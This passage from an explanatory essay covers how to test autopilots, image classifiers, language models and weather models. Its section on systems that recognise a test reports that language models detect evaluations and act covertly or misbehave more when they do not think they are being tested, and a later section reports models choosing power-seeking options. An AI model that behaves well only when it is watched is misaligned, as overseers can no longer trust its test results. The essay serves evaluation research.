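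This result is less serious than it sounds. Even the simple braking rule with a half-second delay is not determinate if testers record only position and speed. At 27.5 metres per second, a car travels almost 14 metres before its brakes act, whereas a car that is already braking has no delay left. The proof about that rule therefore included the remaining delay *r* in the car's state. A similar unrecorded variable may account for part of Apollo's 26 metres. Modular autopilots also fail the test, even though their developers wrote explicit rules for speed and braking. Testers can fix the problem by finding out what else the car's behaviour depends on and including it in the description of the test. That is feasible for a braking controller, but much harder for a network with millions of parameters.

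Each intersection test of the autopilot has four variables: the test car's distance and speed, and the distances of the other two vehicles. With 20 values for each, a single intersection has 160,000 cases. If the autopilot is rational and determinate, and its braking and acceleration vary with speed in a regular way, testers need to run little more than the hardest case for each of the 20 speeds. Otherwise, a pass shows only that the autopilot handled the case they ran.

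Testers could draw cases at random instead of choosing the hardest ones. Hoeffding's bound for held-out tests would then apply, however erratic the system is. But the sample has to match the operational profile, and according to *Testing System Intelligence*, there is not yet a method of sampling driving scenarios that covers real life adequately. Random routes through a simulator are not enough, because Carla's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts.

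### A test that ignored the red light

The traffic-light results show how easily even a careful experiment can produce false acceptance. In these tests the light turned from green to yellow just as the run began, and the hardest cases were designed so that a car could still cross legally. Crossing was usually the right choice, so a car that ignored traffic lights would do well. InterFuser and MILE nearly always crossed, and looked almost correct. But when Li and colleagues then showed the two autopilots a light that was already red, both drove straight through it.

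The same column of the table may contain a false rejection. Transfuser waited every time, which the later paper lists as a failure to make progress. But the intersection was 20 metres wide, and the cross traffic got a green light after five seconds. At its top speed of 4 metres per second, Transfuser would have needed all five seconds to cross the intersection itself, and it started a little way back. The earlier paper had explained that Transfuser had no safe way to cross.

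Simple checks would have caught the first problem sooner. Testers who focus on hard cases also need some easy ones with a different right answer, such as an ordinary red light.

### When researchers rebuilt a famous test

Image recognition gave an early example of how much a result can depend on the particular test set. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and for years researchers ranked their networks by accuracy on the same 50,000 test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Networks that had done well on the old images were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new ones.

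Recht and colleagues concluded that the networks lost accuracy on the new test images because those images were slightly harder. The results did not fit the suspicion that researchers had tuned their networks to the old images over the years. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and the newest ones, which researchers had had the most opportunity to tune, lost no more accuracy than the others.

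In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues explained most of the drop in accuracy on the new test set. The team that built the set had asked several people whether each image matched its label, and had chosen images on which they agreed about as often as they did on the old ones. With so few answers per image, some images got high agreement by luck, so the new set ended up with more ambiguous images than intended. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

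So the old scores were useful for comparing networks but predicted accuracy on new photographs poorly, even when people had gathered those photographs in nearly the same way. A detector's rank is little help to a company that needs to know how often the detector misses someone.

### Equal scores and unequal networks

A ranking can't distinguish between two networks with the same score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained 50 copies of a standard image network, changing only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies were all about 76 per cent accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to about 20 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

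D'Amour and colleagues call the cause *underspecification*. Many different functions fit the training data and the ordinary test equally well, and training produces one of them by chance. The copies differ in ways that show up only when conditions change.

Language models can diverge much further. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual test, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on pairs of this kind ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

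Later work found that ordinary scores are more useful than these examples suggest. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues compared hundreds of networks and found that those with higher ordinary accuracy also did better under many kinds of changed conditions, and that the relationship was almost linear. They also found exceptions, including some sets of medical images, and other researchers have since reported cases in which networks with higher ordinary accuracy did worse after the change.

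Both findings matter to a carmaker. Ordinary accuracy is a reasonable guide when its engineers choose between a weak detector and a strong one. But after they retrain the chosen detector with the same recipe, they can't conclude from an unchanged score that it still handles rain as it did before, so they have to repeat the tests in rain.

### Faults in the measuring instrument

The tests themselves can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, contains 500 problems from real software projects. An AI system proposes a change to the code, and automatic checks determine whether it solves the problem. OpenAI had professional programmers vet the problems in 2024.

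In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and announced that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The company had examined 138 problems that AI systems often failed, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The automatic checks rejected correct solutions to at least 82 of these problems (59.4 per cent), or about a sixth of the whole benchmark. The rate is probably lower for the other 362 problems, because OpenAI selected problems with frequent failures for the audit.

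The audit also found that leading systems had seen some of the problems during training. This inflates scores, because a system can pass by reproducing a solution it has already seen. Scores on SWE-bench Verified therefore reflected both false rejections and false acceptances, and correcting for only one would not give the true figure. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the verdict because it sells systems that compete on this benchmark, but the research group Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

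FrontierMath is Epoch AI's test of very difficult mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Few people can check such problems, which helps explain why so many errors survived.

Faults like these matter more as systems improve. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 4 per cent of questions. A system that gets half the questions wrong will still score about 50 per cent, but one that gets 2 per cent wrong will seem to get about 6 per cent wrong, and two-thirds of those apparent mistakes will be errors in the key. Testers cannot use such a key to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases.

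The formula for a score can also hide large differences in driving. The Carla Leaderboard, a public competition for simulated driving, multiplies the percentage of the route that an autopilot completes by a penalty factor for each incident, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. On one set of routes, Li and colleagues measured nearly equal scores for MILE (19.3) and LMDrive (19.5). MILE completed 91 per cent of the distance with many incidents. LMDrive completed 24 per cent, and had the lightest penalty of the four end-to-end autopilots largely because it drove so little.

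### Systems that can recognise a test

All these tests rely on a system behaving in the test as it would in use. Volkswagen violated this assumption by programming diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only during it. In 2015 American regulators announced that, on the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

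A language model can also behave differently in a test than in real use, even if nobody programmed it to. Researchers call its ability to tell the two apart *evaluation awareness*, a term that implies nothing about consciousness. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as an implausibly easy chance to cheat or a company name that sounds made up.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and measured how well the models could tell them apart. Given a random example of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

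*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* is a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers gave language models chances to break rules covertly and read the reasoning the models wrote before acting. During one training run, the share of cases in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

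The researchers also trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But covert actions became rarer when the model treated the situation as a test in its reasoning, and more common when it did not. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use, and the experiment could not establish how much.

Newer systems have made the problem worse. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated auditor. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal signals connected with being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Apollo Research saw so much awareness of being tested in an early version that it did not expect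 to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

A little arithmetic shows when this undermines a test. Suppose a system recognises a fraction *r* of tests and always behaves well in those, and in the rest it misbehaves at the same rate *m* as in real use. The testers will then measure

(1 − *r*) × *m*

Testers might measure misbehaviour in 1 per cent of tests of a system that recognises a proportion *r* of them and behaves well whenever it does. If *r* is 20.6 per cent, the true rate of misbehaviour is 1.26 per cent, and the error is tolerable. If *r* is 99 per cent, the system misbehaves every time it does not recognise a test.

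Testers don't know *r*. They can count how often a system mentions a test in its written reasoning, but it might respond to the clues without mentioning them. Running more tests of the same kind does not help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of (1 − *r*) × *m*. Drawing the tests at random does not help either if all of them contain clues that real use lacks.

Testers can make *r* smaller by building tests from recordings of real use, or by checking whether behaviour changes when they add or remove clues that the system is being tested. Investigators of Volkswagen's cars could eventually look for the instructions that detected the test. A trained network has no such instructions, though experiments like Anthropic's may reveal signals that also detect tests. Counting failures in actual use avoids the problem, because there is no test to recognise, but by then the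 failures can hurt people.

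## Counting failures in testing and in use

Once a system is in service, engineers can count how often it fails in actual use, without having to imitate those conditions in a test. They hope that the count of dangerous failures will stay at zero. If it does, they have to work out how much that proves.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* on every trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is

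(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*)

The approximation is close when *p* is small. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

*p* = ln(20) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, if a system completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 10,000 trials. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound of 1.2 per cent on the same evidence because it has to work for any error rate.

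The rule works for hours as well as trials. To support aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a system has to run for 3 billion hours without failing. That would take one machine 342,000 years, or 342 years for a thousand machines running at once. The 3 in the formula rises to 4.74 after one failure and 7.75 after three.

As with any statistical test, the trials have to match the operational profile. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testers must rule out gradual changes in the system itself, such as memory slowly filling up.

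### Even odds

To calculate the probability that the system will fail tomorrow, which the rule of three doesn't give, people need some view of the failure rate before the test starts. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini worked out what happens if people start with no information.

1. Before the test, treat every possible failure rate *λ* as equally plausible. Statisticians call this a flat prior.
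2. A system with rate *λ* survives *n* hours with probability e^(−*λn*). By Bayes's rule, a clean record of *n* hours reduces the weight on each rate in proportion to that probability. After scaling to make the total 1, the weight is *n*e^(−*λn*).
3. The chance of surviving another *t* hours is the average of e^(−*λt*) over those weights:

∫ e^(−*λt*) × *n*e^(−*λn*) d*λ* = *n* / (*n* + *t*)

If *t* equals *n*, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year without failing. After 10,000 hours without a failure, its chance of running for a billion more without one is about 1 in 100,000.

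A flat prior gives the rates between one and two failures an hour as much weight as all the rates below one, which few engineers would believe of a finished flight computer. Another standard way to represent ignorance weights each rate by 1/√*λ*, which favours low rates. The chance of surviving another *n* hours then rises from 50 to 71 per cent, and the chance of surviving a billion hours after 10,000 rises to 0.3 per cent. The 50 per cent figure therefore depends on the prior, but with either prior a failure-free record supports little confidence about periods far longer than itself. Evidence about the design can justify a more favourable prior and so reduce the testing needed.

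In the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considered two ways that developers of life-critical software might get round the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the growing intervals between failures. But when failures are very rare, waiting for the next one takes as long as the test that the developers hoped to avoid.

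The other route is redundancy, which means running two separately written programs. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will rarely fail in the same hour. But developers could confirm that independence only by observing how often both programs fail together, which again takes an impossibly long test. They also have reason to doubt it. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

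### How far a car has to drive

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3.00 / (1.09 per 100 million) = 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years.

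Measuring the death rate takes longer than bounding it. To know a rate to within 20 per cent, testers need to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 events. At the human death rate, observing that many would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them.

The same rule requires only 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for police-reported crashes, because these are more common than deaths. But the public may expect self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that "a ratio of ten-to-one is nowhere near good enough". To show that self-driving cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death.

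### What Waymo's cars have done

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. On its safety website, Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human crash rate comes from police records in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most.

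The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from the exact Poisson method, which is standard for counts of rare events, and do not include any uncertainty in the human rate.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
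| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences of this size. They also vary a good deal by type of crash.

| Crashes with any injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
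| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes that remain, and in most of the serious ones another driver hits the driverless car. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined rear-end crashes of several companies' driverless cars that led to an injury, a tow or an opened airbag. The driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times for each time they hit the vehicle ahead. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one.

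Waymo's own staff produced these comparisons. In a peer-reviewed paper published in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company applied the same method to 56.7 million miles of driving. According to Waymo's summary of that paper, injury crashes with pedestrians were 92 per cent rarer and those at intersections 96 per cent rarer. These figures are close to those for a record nearly five times as long. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also studied insurance claims over 25 million miles, which avoids relying on police reports. They found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Compared with recent car models only, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

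In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published an independent check. *Rise of the machines*, by Eric Teoh and colleagues, reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough for a police report than human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. A count of 64 gives an interval of roughly 60 to 76 per cent for the reduction.

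The average combines very different results from individual cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco, and an increase of 4 per cent in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because, according to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there, a distance in which an average human driver would have about two crashes. The San Francisco figure is more puzzling, since Waymo claims 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in the Bay Area. IIHS covered an earlier period and counted all police-reportable crashes, not only those with injuries, while Waymo's weighting raises the human rate for busy districts. The two figures alone are not enough to determine how much each of these differences matters.

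### Deaths are still unsettled

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, three or four deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles of human driving.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have been just about enough to meet Kalra and Paddock's 275-million-mile benchmark if nobody had died. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. The Waymo was not at fault, but the comparisons count crashes regardless of fault for both Waymo and human drivers. With one death, the upper bound on the fatality rate is 4.74 / 271.3 million, or 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles,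 which is above the human rate.

This may change soon. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the fleet drove about 100 million in the following six months. At that pace, it would reach 431 million miles in about ten more months, and with only one death, the bound would then fall below 1.1. Even then, the comparison would be rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

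### Are both sides counting the same crashes?

American regulators require companies like Waymo to report any contact that causes damage or injury, but human drivers often don't report their crashes. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage and 32 per cent of those with injuries are never reported to police. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for unreported ones. Without that correction, its 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent. It does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably favour the human drivers slightly.

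IIHS dealt with the same problem by reading the companies' descriptions of each crash and keeping only the crashes that a person would normally report. Jang used a language model to apply a similar test to crashes from all operators, and found that the descriptions often left out facts that the companies had entered elsewhere on the form. Nearly half of the crashes for which the form named a police agency failed the test because the description never mentioned the police. Any count that relies on these descriptions may be too low. Waymo's figures for injuries and airbags largely avoid this weakness because they use the form's separate fields instead.

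Jang found that the robotaxi had no passenger in 52 per cent of driverless crashes, so there was nobody inside to be hurt. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was hurt in 14 per cent of those with an empty robotaxi and 44 per cent of those with an occupied one, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap in severity between robotaxis and human drivers.

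That concerns how severe the crashes are, not how often they happen, so it doesn't remove 42 per cent of Waymo's advantage. By a rough estimate, if every Waymo crash had been as likely to injure somebody as Jang's crashes with occupied cars, injury crashes would have been 56 per cent more common, and the reduction would have been 72 per cent instead of 82. Waymo also points out that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags open show a similar reduction.

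The average human driver is arguably a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that its comparison is meant to show the effect of replacing the driving that happens now. That is a fair answer where public health is concerned, but a sober and careful passenger may want to know whether Waymo's system drives better than they do. Crash data cannot be used to work this out, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober.

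### Other roads, other weather, other software

These figures apply only to the places where the cars drove. Waymo acknowledges that its cities have no appreciable snow, so its 271 million miles provide no direct evidence about driving in a Norwegian winter. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Slower crashes do less harm, and Waymo's weighting by district adjusts for only part of this difference in streets. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

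The system itself also changes. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, which makes the total a poor guide to the latest one. It defends this by saying, correctly, that the practice is normal in road safety research and that smaller groups would give less certain results.

In the first half of 2026 the fleet drove about 17 million miles a month. If Waymo released new software and had no serious-injury crashes in the following month, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.18 such crashes per million miles, only just below the human rate of 0.21. If the new software doubled the rate of injury crashes for that month, there would be about 11 extra crashes, and the overall reduction would slip from 82 to 81 per cent, a change that people following the total would hardly notice.

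Waymo evaluates each new version before approving it, without relying on these totals, and describes the crash record as a later check on whether that evaluation process works. The record can support the process only if the process stays as good as it was, which is an assumption about the company as well as its cars.

### Hazards that the averages hid

Suppose a car meets some unusual hazard once in ten million miles and injures somebody half the time. That would add 0.05 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's rate of 0.67, which is well within the margin of error. The fleet could therefore have an excellent overall record while handling that hazard badly. Recalls and official investigations show what some of these hazards are.

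In Austin, Waymo's cars kept passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes a letter from November 2025 in which the school district listed 19 violations. In one, the car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo updated its software that month, but the district counted at least five violations after the company said the problem was fixed. A recall followed in December. A year later NHTSA opened another inquiry, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations occurred after the fix.

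A count of injury crashes does not include these violations unless a car hits a child. They also do not give a failure rate, which would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars had encountered. They do show that the fault was real and that the first repair failed.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) explains that the software had recognised the water and slowed the car, but then let it continue. Better detection of water would not have helped. Only one car was in this incident, but Waymo recalled 3,791 because they all ran software with the same defect.

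Shared software also undermines the assumption that trials are independent. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many robotaxis stopped in the road and blocked traffic. When the same event affects a thousand cars running the same software, their results are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

*Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies, 2026) describes a collision in May 2026. A police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo by hand to stop, and it did. Passing cars then hid the officer from view. The junction looked clear, so the Waymo moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. The right decision depended on the officer's earlier order, so a tester who only checked whether the car obeyed hand signals would have passed it.

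The freeway cases are the most instructive because Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 cars after its cars drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). It kept the cars off freeways while it worked on a fix. Between 1 October and 6 November, cars entered closed lanes eight more times. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November and that three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. California then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways in the rest of the country.

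Waymo said that none of the eleven autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, but this is weak evidence of safety. With only eleven trials, the exact formula is better than the rule of three, and it gives an upper bound of 24 per cent on the chance of a collision. The record is therefore consistent with a nearly one-in-four chance of hitting something each time a car entered a closed lane.

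The cars' overall record in their cities is still much better than that of human drivers, who also drive into floods and past school buses. But someone approving the cars for freeways or a new city needs evidence about the situations there, and a total from other streets can't provide it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

For language models, the gap between testing and use is even wider. A safety test usually has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while the models answer billions of queries a day. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight collections of test prompts, including HarmBench, which has 400. If a model gives no harmful answers to those 400 prompts, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.75 per cent on its rate of harmful answers to prompts of that kind. At a million such prompts a day, there could be up to 7,500 harmful answers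 daily.

Comparing two models is harder. If one gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of prompts and the other to 0.5 per cent, testers using the eight collections would have only a 15 to 59 per cent chance of detecting the difference, depending on the collection. For an 80 per cent chance, they would need about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Counting failures discards useful information, because it treats a prompt that nearly worked the same as one that had almost no chance of working. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that information. A language model's answers vary, so each query has some probability of producing the harmful behaviour, even if the model refuses it in testing. The researchers could measure very small probabilities without waiting for a harmful answer, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token,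 and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular answer gives the probability of that answer. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they studied the company's own models.

The method has four steps.

1. Measure this probability, *p*, for every query in the test.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as the query becomes more dangerous.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
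4. Extend the line to the rarity that matters in use, such as the most dangerous query in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. The highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line nearly straight at the highest values.

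The danger can grow quickly. If *p* is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in rarity along a straight line multiplies the exponent by the same factor, which is two-thirds in this invented example.

| Rarity of the query | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^(−2.67), or about 1 in 460 | forecast |
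| 1 in 100,000 | 10^(−1.78), or about 1 in 60 | forecast |

A test of 1,000 such queries would almost certainly produce no harmful answer, but someone who sends 100,000 should expect to find one that produces a harmful answer about once in every 60 times it is sent. The risk can also add up when no single query is especially likely to succeed. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent.

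Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries designed to extract instructions for ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological hazards. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with what happened in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been far off. With 900 test queries and 90,000 in use, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

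For comparison, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. Its forecasts were too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind because they give developers false reassurance. When the researchers forecast how often a query would exceed some level of danger, the new method was typically wrong by a factor of about six, and the bell curve by a factor of thousands.

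Most of these tests tracked one exact wording of the harmful answer, though a model can phrase the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast fairly accurately how often different background instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking options in multiple-choice questions, but a model may behave differently when it acts freely.

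The method depends on ten measurements, and a sample of a few hundred queries may contain none of the most dangerous ones. If another kind of query works differently, the line will not show it. The largest test sets were also at most about a thousand times larger than the samples, whereas forecasting a billion queries from a thousand means extending the line a million-fold. Jones and colleagues think this would work, but generating enough queries to check would cost too much.

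The forecasts also assume that the queries in use come from the same source as those in the test. Past conversations may be a good guide to what ordinary users will ask, but not to what an attacker who learns from each refusal will try. Jones and colleagues suggest running the forecasts continuously while a model is in service, so that developers can update them as the queries change.

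## Learned and physical models compared in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, so they can score far more predictions than the makers of cars or chatbots can. For the same task, they have both physical models, which use long-established laws of atmospheric motion, and neural networks, which researchers have trained in recent years to forecast the weather without those laws.

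### How each forecast works

A physical forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, which a computer assembles from satellite, balloon and ground measurements. The computer divides the air into boxes and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each one. It uses Newton's laws of motion and the conservation of mass and energy to calculate how these numbers will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast time. Clouds and gusts smaller than a box do not appear in the equations, so modellers represent their average effect with simpler formulas, whose constants they adjust to fit observations.

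Learned weather models are usually compared with the physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). According to *MAUSAM* (2025), ECMWF's main forecast in 2022, called HRES, used grid boxes 9 kilometres wide and covered the next ten days. ECMWF also ran an *ensemble* of 50 coarser forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 15 of the 50 predict a temperature above 35 degrees, forecasters can estimate the chance of that at about 30 per cent.

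Developers of learned weather models usually train a network on data from 1979 onwards in ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. The network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six hours later, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the average squared error. To forecast ten days ahead, forecasters run the network 40 times, using each output as the next input.

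Learned weather models depend on physical ones, even when their forecasts are more accurate. The ERA5 data they learn from comes from a physical model that fills the gaps between measurements, and most learned forecasts start from a physical system's estimate of the current weather.

### Average skill

In 2022 Google DeepMind introduced GraphCast, a network that produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that the network beat the best physical forecasts of the same type on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

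ECMWF put its learned system, AIFS, into service in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. It runs both alongside its physical model, so it has less reason than a vendor to favour either kind. ECMWF reports that the learned forecasts are more accurate for most quantities, near the ground and higher up. AIFS has since begun to forecast wave heights, and *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) found that its errors were about 10 per cent smaller than the physical system's when checked against buoys and satellites. A five-day wave forecast from AIFS is therefore about as accurate as a four-day forecast from the physical system.

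The newest comparisons are often between learned systems. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) compares Google's latest network with the AIFS ensemble and reports an improvement of about 10 per cent for the upper atmosphere in the first forecast week. Google ran this test itself, and it covered only six weeks in July and August 2026. Physical forecasts are improving too. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that errors in its physical ensemble's forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground fell by 10 per cent.

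These results pose a problem for Sifakis, who ranks scientific knowledge above the empirical generalisations of neural networks. A network that contains none of the laws of motion now usually predicts the weather better than physical models based on them, even though the laws themselves are not in doubt. The likely reason is that physical models only approximate those laws, dividing the atmosphere into coarse grid boxes and simplifying the behaviour of clouds, while a network trained on past weather is not tied to the same simplifications.

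### A change that the weather did not cause

Soon after AIFS entered service, it began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a problem staff nicknamed "rain pox". In its slides, ECMWF (2026) traced the problem to an update of the physical system that had changed the soil-moisture values AIFS received. The network had learned an unphysical link between soil moisture and rainfall. ECMWF corrected the inputs and retrained the network with less emphasis on soil moisture.

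This was a distribution shift unrelated to the weather. A milder case followed in 2026, when ECMWF upgraded the physical system again and the learned forecasts got worse in places, especially in the Arctic. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* explains that training on prototype data from the upgraded system recovered some of the loss. Even then, the learned ensemble's Arctic temperature forecasts were generally still better than the physical ones.

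### Removing the strongest storms

Average scores mostly measure how well a model forecasts ordinary weather, but people most need warnings of storms and heat beyond anything they have experienced. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, an early learned model that needs little enough computing power to be trained many times.

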